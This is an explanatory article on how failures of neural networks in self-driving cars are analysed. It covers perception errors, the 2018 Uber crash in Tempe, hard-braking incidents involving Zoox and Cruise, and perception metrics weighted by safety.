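# Failure analysis of neural networks in self-driving vehicles

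## What is failure analysis, and where do self-driving cars use neural networks?

Failure analysis means finding out where a system goes wrong, why, how often and with what harm, then repairing it and checking the repair. Neural networks make this difficult because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusted on examples. Engineers can't look in the code for the rule that produced a given error, because no one wrote it. Researchers developed most methods for analysing these failures on networks that label pictures or continue text, where mistakes usually do little harm and tests are quick to repeat many times.

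Self-driving vehicles now depend on networks of the same kind. The networks detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk, and increasingly they also choose the car's path. In November 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was operating driverless taxis in 15 cities and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to 网易科技's *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* (2026), a Chinese review of the industry. Tesla has also extended its Robotaxi service to Miami.

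### The cycle, on two small models

Suppose a network sorts photographs of speed-limit signs by the number on the sign, and gets 300 wrong out of 10,000 that it did not meet in training. The analyst starts by collecting those 300, each with the right answer beside the network's answer. An overall error rate of 3% gives no hint of what to mend, so the next job is to group them. Perhaps 120 of the 300 show a sign with the low sun behind it, although only 400 of the 10,000 photographs are like that. The error rate is then 30% among backlit signs and under 2% everywhere else. (Researchers call such a group an error slice.)

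That still leaves the cause unknown. Glare may have erased the digits from the picture, in which case no network could read them, or the training photographs may have included hardly any backlit signs. If people can easily read the signs in the photographs the network failed on, the second explanation seems much more likely, and adding backlit examples to the training data would test it.

The analyst needs to estimate separately how often a failure occurs and how much harm it could do. Backlit signs were 4% of this test set, but a car that drives west every winter afternoon will encounter them far more often. Misreading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is much worse than misreading 50 as 30. After retraining the network on new photographs, the analyst needs to test it on other backlit signs that were not used in the repair. The analyst also needs to rerun the old test set, because retraining changes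 weights throughout the network and can cause errors on signs it used to read correctly.

A sequence model takes its input in order, and often its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. A phone keyboard, for example, can write a whole sentence by suggesting one word after another. If the twelfth word is absurd, the error may have occurred at the third, with every later word a sensible continuation of a bad start. The analyst therefore has to save the whole sentence, not just the absurd word. To test whether the third word was the cause, the analyst replaces it with a better one, lets the model continue, and checks whether the twelfth comes out right. An early error that spoils nine later words counts as one failure. Driving is more like the keyboard than the sign reader because each turn of the wheel changes what the cameras record next.

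Waymo runs a version of this cycle on its own taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an evaluation model, the Critic, that flags poor driving in driving logs. Waymo then generates a better manoeuvre for each flagged event, trains the driving model on it and reruns the situation in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. The new version goes onto the road only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the grouping step, in which automatic labelling tools sort the extracted data into categories.

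Waymo derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from one large underlying model, so a blind spot that all three inherited could go undetected. Waymo acknowledges the more general danger that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". It also uses complaints and comments from riders and residents, which at least come from outside this family of models.

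### One pedestrian, from the sensors to the brakes

A woman steps off the kerb between two parked vans, 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 kilometres an hour. The car covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly 14 metres to make a hard stop on dry asphalt. It therefore has a little under two seconds to complete the steps described below and start braking.

A self-driving car first collects data from its sensors. On a Waymo car, lidar times laser pulses to measure the shape and distance of objects, cameras capture colour and writing, and radar measures speed and keeps working in rain, fog or dust. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its Cybercab has eight, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

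A detection network then turns the sensor data into boxes, each marking an object's position. If the network draws no box around the woman, that is a false negative. A false positive is a box where there is nothing to hit, such as around a puff of steam or a reflection. The network can also find her but put the box in the wrong place or make it the wrong size, which engineers call a localisation error. A box half a metre too close to the kerb may wrongly place her outside the car's lane.

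Classification labels each detected object as, for example, a pedestrian, cyclist or car. One network usually does both detection and classification, but their errors are worth distinguishing. A misclassification is a wrong label on a real object. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooter riders. A detector would generally label them as pedestrians, because many training sets date from before the scooters arrived. This error can mislead the later stages that use the label, because a scooter moves several times faster than someone on foot.

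Tracking links the woman's current box to her box from a moment ago, which gives her direction and, in a system that relies on cameras, her speed. Tracking depends on the earlier stages. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, changing labels interfered with this link. From the track, a prediction model estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares the car's possible paths with that estimate and picks one, here a hard stop. Control converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle.

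Neural networks handle more of the driving task in some cars than in others. Openpilot, for example, is a driver-assistance program that works with more than 250 car models. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, describes how openpilot uses a single network to turn camera images into fifteen kinds of output, including the lane lines, the road edges, the vehicle ahead and a draft plan. Separate planning software uses these outputs, and a conventional controller issues the commands to brake or steer.

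### Modules, single networks and models that give reasons

A system with a separate component for each of these jobs is called modular. Waymo's early cars, for example, had one model for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for telling when a light turned green. This design makes failure analysis easier. If the car failed to brake for the woman, an engineer can check each component's output in turn and find the first one that was wrong.

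The drawback of a modular system is that its components pass on only the information its designers chose in advance. If they represent a pedestrian as a position, a speed and a label, the planner never receives other details, such as the turn of a head or a hand on a pram. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said at a conference that the modular approach was much easier to debug, but that writing human driving values down as code turned out to be very hard (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

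An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust every layer, working backward through the network. In Tesla's system, according to Elluswamy's description in Teslarati, this process runs from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Because developers don't have to specify what the middle layers represent, they can't simply read it off after training.

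Modular and end-to-end systems overlap more than the marketing suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system with distinct modules can be trained that way too. Waymo's current design, for example, has a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) for odd scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road, and a third component that combines their outputs and proposes a path. During training, errors are passed back through all three. But the design still keeps an explicit list of objects, which engineers can compare with what was on the street. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

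A vision-language-action model also outputs text. NVIDIA reports that its Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, can produce a path, a short label for the intended action such as "yield", and a written account of the reasoning behind it. The model has 34 billion weights, with 32 billion in the part that reasons and 2 billion in the part that generates the path. It is too large for a car, so developers use it to train a smaller model, which has around 2 billion weights according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit. The Chinese carmaker XPENG has removed the language step from its second-generation model, which goes directly from images to actions.

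The written reasons a model gives are not fully reliable evidence about a failure. A model can produce the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" together with a braking path even if the pedestrian didn't cause the braking. Analysts can test this by removing the pedestrian from the recorded scene and checking whether the car still slows.

All of these designs were on the road or close to it in 2026. Waymo ran its hybrid design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies developing single end-to-end networks. Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* reports that end-to-end designs had become the dominant approach in China by March 2026, when XPENG was about to send its new model to customers. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network beside a conventional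 safety system.

Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end driving and found that it didn't meet the company's safety requirements. That may be true, but Axios notes that Waymo would also benefit if regulators adopted its standards, because it has a long head start. Understanding AI argues that both camps exaggerate, and found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly undivided network. Whichever design performs better, they differ in the evidence available after an error. If a system produces a list of detected objects, an investigator can at least check whether a pedestrian was on it.

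### Who has to notice the error, and on which roads

The consequences of a wrong output depend on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). Most of the discussion concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and has to step in when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the system does all of this, including getting the car to a safe state when it cannot continue. The levels assign duties rather than measure skill, so a Level 2 system may drive very well.

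Tesla's system is Level 2, and its customers remain legally responsible for the car while it drives itself, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo calls the hope of improving such a system step by step to Level 4 a "false summit". One reason Waymo gives is that human supervision can mask problems in situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone. As a result, some errors never become recorded failures that an analyst could study, because a driver braked first.

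Even a Level 4 system has limits on where it may drive. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the operational design domain as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can include place, time of day, weather and the state of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and sensor range. A system designed for dry motorways need not be able to handle a mountain pass in snow, but it has failed if it drives up the pass without recognising that it has left its domain.

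The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Abrecht and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch argue that nobody can specify such a domain in full detail. "Urban intersection, daylight, light rain" covers a practically infinite number of camera images, but developers train and test on a finite sample of them. The domain also changes while its description stays the same, as it did when electric scooters appeared on city streets.

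### When nothing is broken

Car engineers have long had methods for dealing with parts that break. But a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when it runs as designed on working hardware. ISO wrote a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality".

In ISO's account, the causal chain begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness that has no effect until a triggering condition on the road activates it. The weakness may be in the specification (it omits an uncommon road sign) or in the performance (the sensor's range is too short, or the classifier is not accurate enough). Once activated, it makes the component give a wrong output, which can lead to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a car ahead and brakes. The weakness is the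 inaccurate perception, the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a car on that occasion, and the hazard is unnecessary hard braking in fast traffic.

The chain can stop at any link. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a network shown an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on, but if it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the car still stops, although the output is just as wrong. A single weakness is often not enough to produce a dangerous path. A camera network may miss the woman between the vans while the lidar detects her, so the path becomes dangerous only if a second weakness is triggered at the same moment.

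The cycle's estimate of frequency and harm corresponds to ISO's formal definition of risk, which combines how probable a harm is with how severe it is. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't account for risk in this way. It counts every example equally, so missing a child can count the same as missing a traffic cone unless the developers build in the difference.

Faults fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. The simplest kind is a broken part, such as a camera that stops sending pictures because its cable has come loose. Hardware faults inside the computer are harder to spot. Cosmic radiation or low voltage can flip bits in memory, and if those bits store one of the network's weights, the network keeps running with a wrong value.

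Schmedding and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. They flipped two bits in a single weight, drove a set route, and repeated the test with other weights. One of their two systems, a research agent that drives with no human backup, had no hazardous runs without faults. With a fault in a randomly chosen weight, 5.9% of its runs ended in a crash, and this rose to 14% when the weight was chosen from the 50 that mattered most to the network's accuracy. They ranked the weights by multiplying each one by its gradient (how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in that weight) and squaring the result.

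The other system was openpilot, which is Level 2. After random faults, it handed control back to the driver in about 21% of runs, and only 0.1% ended in a collision. The two systems drove in different set-ups, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the researchers attributed openpilot's low collision rate to the handovers.

A flipped bit and a badly trained network can produce the same symptoms: the car swerves, and the log shows a wrong path. An engineer can tell them apart by running the same sensor recording through a clean copy of the network's weights. If the path is now correct, the fault was probably in that car's hardware. If the error recurs, every car with the same software will make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

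## How does a wrong label become a crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's log shows no sensor or system failure. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then gave her a series of wrong labels while the car barely slowed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the logs from Uber and published a timeline detailed enough to trace the error from the sensors to the brakes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

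### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. There was no crosswalk. It was dark, but street lamps lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
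| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
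| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |

Uber's software predicted an object's path by combining the typical goal for its label with its tracking history, the list of places where the software had already detected it. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labeled "other" was unknown and had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its history and started again as if a new object had appeared.

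The software therefore treated Herzberg either as a new, stationary object or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. Neither prediction had her moving sideways, although she was doing so the whole time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds, that plan was no longer possible.

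The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that even when the software correctly labeled someone as a pedestrian, it gave them no goal if they were not near a crosswalk. It could still use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it continued to label them as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people cross in such places. It trained its safety drivers to watch for them, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told the NTSB that they had encountered jaywalkers during tests. In ISO's terms, the software had two weaknesses. Its classifier performed badly on a person pushing a bicycle, and its specification left out jaywalking, which is ordinary pedestrian behaviour.

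### How much room the car had

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Uber limited its software to braking at 7 metres per second squared. At first detection the car was doing 44.3 mph (19.8 metres per second), so it needed 19.8² / (2 × 7), or about 28 metres, to stop. According to the NTSB, it travelled 107 metres in the 5.6 seconds from then until the impact, roughly four times the distance it needed.

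By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had slowed to 43.2 mph for a planned right turn. It had about 23 metres left and needed about 27 to stop. On these figures, it had been too late to stop for about a fifth of a second.

This calculation ignores delays in the computer and the brakes, as well as a limit on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. Uber set that limit at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking. Including the jerk limit raises the stopping distance at first detection from 28 metres to about 41, still far less than the 111 metres available. The last chance to stop then comes earlier, about 2.1 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, when the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, the car had around 50 metres left. A correct prediction at that moment would have been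 just early enough for the car to stop, if the delays were short.

Braking can reduce the impact speed even when a car can't stop in time. Had the brakes reached 7 m/s² instantly at 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit at about 16 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit, it would have hit at about 34 mph, losing most of that benefit. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

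The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police found that it could slow at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, so it could have stopped from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres. In principle, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have stopped the car in time, but not if braking had begun 0.15 seconds later.

### Why the brakes waited

The car did not brake hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking or more jerk than its limits allowed. When the software detected one, it held back the braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert that action suppression had begun. At 43 mph, the car covers about 19 metres in that time.

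If the danger remained after that second and hard braking could still prevent the collision, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the software was designed to sound an alert and begin to slow gently instead. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in one frame out of every 10,000. An error rate of 0.01% would be excellent on an image benchmark, but at 10 frames a second the detector processes 36,000 frames and raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a real emergency occurs once in 100 hours of driving, the car will brake unnecessarily 360 times for each real emergency.

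Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence the detector needs before the car reacts, but then it will miss more real hazards. They can also require two alarms in a row, which delays the reaction by a tenth of a second, or 2 metres at Tempe speeds. This would cut false alarms from 3.6 an hour to about one in 2,800 hours if errors in successive frames were independent, but whatever made a shadow look like a person in one frame is usually still there in the next. Developers are therefore tempted to wait longer. Uber's delay lasted ten frames, and it applied only in emergencies, when the car had the least time to spare.

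False alarms injure people too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated sudden braking by the cars of Zoox, a robotaxi developer. NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In one, according to Zoox, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Zoox argued that the braking was not a safety defect because such situations were rare and the harm was minor, but it filed a recall after NHTSA disagreed.

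Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a similar problem on a larger scale. NHTSA analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking by Cruise cars and found 10 crashes with four injuries (ABC News, *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*). Many of the stops may have been justified, so the figures don't give a crash rate for false alarms. In three of the cases that prompted the investigation, Cruise cars braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, which made a rear-end collision more likely.

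None of these collisions killed anyone. A needless stop usually does less harm than failing to detect a pedestrian, but it can happen far more often, so designers can't simply prioritize preventing one error over the other. Uber's mistake was to deal with false alarms by holding back the brakes whether or not someone was really there.

### The two backups

Uber's design relied on something outside its software to catch the software's errors. One of two possible backups was the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not prioritize conflicting commands.

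Volvo later simulated the crash with its system turned on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 of them, usually because braking delayed it long enough for her to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system's pedestrian function worked. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with the same model and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

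No federal rule required automatic emergency braking on cars in 2018, so switching it off broke no federal safety standard. A later rule requires it, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles by September 2029 (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). However, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left it unclear when the rule will take effect and in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

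The other backup was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Vasquez glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. The final glance started about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

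The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that Vasquez was instead looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

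Uber had made a lapse like this more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the drivers but seldom reviewed the footage. The reviews it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People get worse at watching for failures as failures become rarer, which is a problem for supervising test vehicles generally.

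### Did the wrong label cause the crash?

Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that the changing labels prevented the car from braking or steering away. The NTSB's technical report partly supports this, since it links the changes to the failure to predict Herzberg's path. We can test how far the claim holds by changing one factor at a time and asking whether the car would still have hit her.

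The misclassification was a cause in the sense that, with a steady and correct label, the software might well have predicted the crossing from her measured velocity with several seconds to spare. But if the software had kept its tracking history, even with equally wrong labels, it would have had a series of positions moving steadily across the road at walking pace, which is hard to mistake for a car following its lane. That history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had held long enough for a short history to build up, and the software still predicted a path along the lane, evidently because the goal it assumed for her could outweigh a little contrary evidence.

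The "bicycle" label at 2.5 seconds fits the press version even less well. The label is nearly right for a person pushing a bicycle, and people would probably forgive it in an image classifier. It still led to a badly wrong predicted path, because the software was designed on the assumption that bicycles travel along lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists both cross roads, and a predictor that allowed for this would have depended much less on which label it was given.

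Even with the same labels and predictions, Herzberg might have lived if the car had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, if Volvo's system had been on, or if the safety driver had been watching. The late braking was the least likely of these to have saved her, given the jerk limit. The wrong label started the sequence, but it led to a crash only because of Uber's design choices and the failure of all the backups.

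The NTSB instead named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It sensibly expected wrong labels from a system still in development, and criticised Uber for failing to plan for them. But it also described humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. By that reasoning, Uber should have expected an inattentive driver too, so naming the driver's inattention as the probable cause seems to understate the company's part.

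According to the NTSB, the software did not label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and Uber had not designed it to consider jaywalkers. This better explains why the software assigned her no goal than why it mislabeled her, since the same report says the software could identify pedestrians. The report does not describe in technical detail how her location affected the classifier. The bicycle may also have contributed to the error by changing her outline, or the training data may have included few people pushing bicycles across a road at night. Removing the bicycle from the recorded lidar data and rerunning the old software would show whether the bicycle mattered.

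Uber did run a newer version of its software, from September 2018, on the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that this version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. By then Uber had changed a good deal:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
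- It could give pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to soften a collision that it could not prevent.

The new version also contained other changes and got the label right early, so the run doesn't show whether keeping the history would have been enough with the old labels. The test also used only the case that everyone at Uber had been studying. A stronger test would have included other people crossing with bicycles, prams or shopping trolleys, and added the changes one at a time.

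When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on, having moved its own radars to another frequency. It put two people in each car again, and a camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second delay. This suggests the delay had not been essential, at least on the new route, a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh driven at no more than 25 mph. It is weak evidence about Tempe's 45 mph roads. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

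### Why the stakes are higher than on an image benchmark

Mislabelling a pedestrian as a bicycle on an image benchmark only lowers the score, but a self-driving car must correct the error in time to brake. In Tempe, the car was travelling about 2 metres every tenth of a second. Halving its speed would have doubled the time available to correct the label and cut the braking distance from 28 metres to 7. The same error rate is therefore much more dangerous on a fast road than in a car park.

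A network in a car sees the same person many times, often through several kinds of sensor, so most single-frame errors disappear without affecting the car. Errors matter when they last or damage a later stage. A benchmark that scores each picture separately would count the wrong labels given to Herzberg as a handful of ordinary mistakes. It would not show that each change of label also erased the system's record of her movement, which is one reason to use measures that weight errors by severity.

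The person harmed by the error may also have had no part in the decision to run the test. Uber chose the software, the route and the staffing, and Vasquez had at least taken the job, but Herzberg was only crossing the road. The NTSB found that she was crossing illegally and that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement, but any car that drives in a city has to cope with people who cross carelessly.

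A flaw in one self-driving car is usually a flaw in the whole fleet. Every Volvo in Uber's test fleet was running the same system, and that fleet had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Human drivers make many mistakes too, but one driver's blind spot doesn't spread to other drivers. If some combination of circumstances defeats a system once in a million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet it about every ten days.

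Repairs spread across a fleet the same way, and a bad update would spread just as quickly. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis for the braking problem, and Zoox had fixed its whole fleet with software updates before it filed its recall.

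## Which perception errors matter most for safety?

Researchers usually compare object detectors by average precision, a score that counts errors without regard to their consequences. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 25 metres ahead, while a second pedestrian walks away along the pavement. Failing to detect the first pedestrian could kill her and failing to detect the second would probably change nothing, but both misses can lower average precision by the same amount.

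### How average precision works

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence between 0 and 1. A scoring program matches these boxes to the real objects, which people have marked beforehand. A box is a true positive (TP) if it has the right label and overlaps a marked box enough. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and benchmarks often require at least 0.5 or 0.7. The remaining boxes are false positives (FP), and the objects left unmatched are false negatives (FN). The program then calculates two ratios:

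precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more of the real objects, which raises recall, but usually lets in more false positives. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision P against recall R:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision (AP) for each class of object. If a test contains ten pedestrians and the detector finds nine with no false alarms, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so its AP for pedestrians is 0.9 regardless of which one it missed.

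Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that mAP also weights false positives equally, so a phantom object directly in front of the car lowers the score about as much as one 30 metres behind it. They concede that equal weights are hard to improve on if nobody knows what the detector is for, but in a car we do know this.

Errors of position can matter just as much. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) started with perfect detections and shifted every object within 20 metres of the car by 0.6 metres, either closer or farther away. The mAP was about 83 in both cases. But in simulated driving, the car's score rose slightly from 0.928 to 0.935 when objects were shifted closer, and fell to 0.858 when they were shifted farther away. Their own version of mAP, which rejects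 boxes placed too far away, was 77 for the closer shift and 25 for the farther one. It seems to overcorrect for distant objects, since shifting those farther away also cut it to 25 but barely changed the driving score.

### Weighting errors by danger and damage

One alternative is to give each missed object a weight based on how likely a collision is and how much harm it would do. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe an early version, first published in 2020. They predict where each road user will go and check whether a missed one will come too close to the car. If so, they estimate the impact speed and multiply the detector's score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury or 0 for a probable death. In one recorded street scene, a detector found five of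 nine road users with no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. One of the four it missed was a cyclist, which reduced the safety score to 0. (They had increased the recorded speeds to create a possible collision.)

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replaced these steps with a continuous weight, W = C × I. The criticality C depends mainly on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

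C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

A stopped vehicle 25 metres ahead of our car is 1.9 seconds away and gets a C of 0.87. At four seconds, C is only 0.01. The severity I comes from crash statistics. For a pedestrian of age A, hit at V km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

For a 40-year-old at our car's speed, this is 76%, which the scale converts to an I of 0.61. In the final score, the worst object counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts four times as much. If the pedestrian in the lane has a C of 1 and nobody else is in danger, missing her reduces the score from 1 to 0.39.

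Gamerdinger and colleagues compared a safety score with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on 159 crash scenarios using a statistically simulated detector. F1 averaged 0.974, while the safety score for objects averaged 0.697. Including lane detection errors lowered the average safety score to 0.552. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left at a junction. As the car came closer over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

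### Measuring the effort needed to avoid a crash

A second approach asks how hard the car would have to brake or steer once it noticed the object. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate this from the laws of motion. If the car is closing on an object at speed v, the gap is R and the car takes time t to react, the braking it needs is

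a = v² / (2(R − vt))

They use a longer version of the formula for missed vehicles that are speeding up or slowing down. With no reaction delay, our car must brake at 13.4² / (2 × 25), or about 3.6 m/s². If the detector finds the pedestrian one second later, the gap is 11.6 metres and the car must brake at about 7.7 m/s².

| Needed to avoid the pedestrian (m/s²) | Detected at 25 m | Detected one second later |
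|---|---|---|
| Braking, no reaction delay | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Braking, 0.3-second delay | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| Steering, 0.3-second delay | 1.3 | 10.3 |

Kaul and colleagues assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and an emergency braking limit of 10 m/s². Under these assumptions, the late detection leaves the car unable to stop in time. It probably couldn't swerve either. The sideways acceleration needed to swerve is 2y / T², where y is the sideways distance the car must move (here about 1.65 metres, including a safety margin) and T is the time left after the delay. If the pedestrian had been 80 metres away, the same one-second lapse would have raised the braking needed only from 1.1 to 1.3 m/s². Both cases would add the same number of missed frames to an average-precision score.

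Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment while the detector was missing it. They score a phantom object by the loss of speed it would cause, which is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by the time the phantom lasted. One phantom stayed in front of a car for 19 seconds and never required more than gentle braking, but its score was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

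Across three detection systems and two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. On nuScenes, the system that combined cameras with lidar lost a total of 4,723 m/s of speed to phantom cars, against 60,242 m/s for the worst system. But it also had the highest number of critical missed cars, 919 against 696. Some of these differences may come from using the same confidence threshold for all three systems, even though their confidence scores aren't equivalent.

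Even the errors above the threshold were mostly harmless. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, because the first filter checked only whether the two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, ignoring lanes and barriers. A stricter filter, which extended each vehicle's current motion, cut critical misses of cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47, but it could also discard real dangers, such as a car that is about to turn.

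### Comparing the planner's output with and without the error

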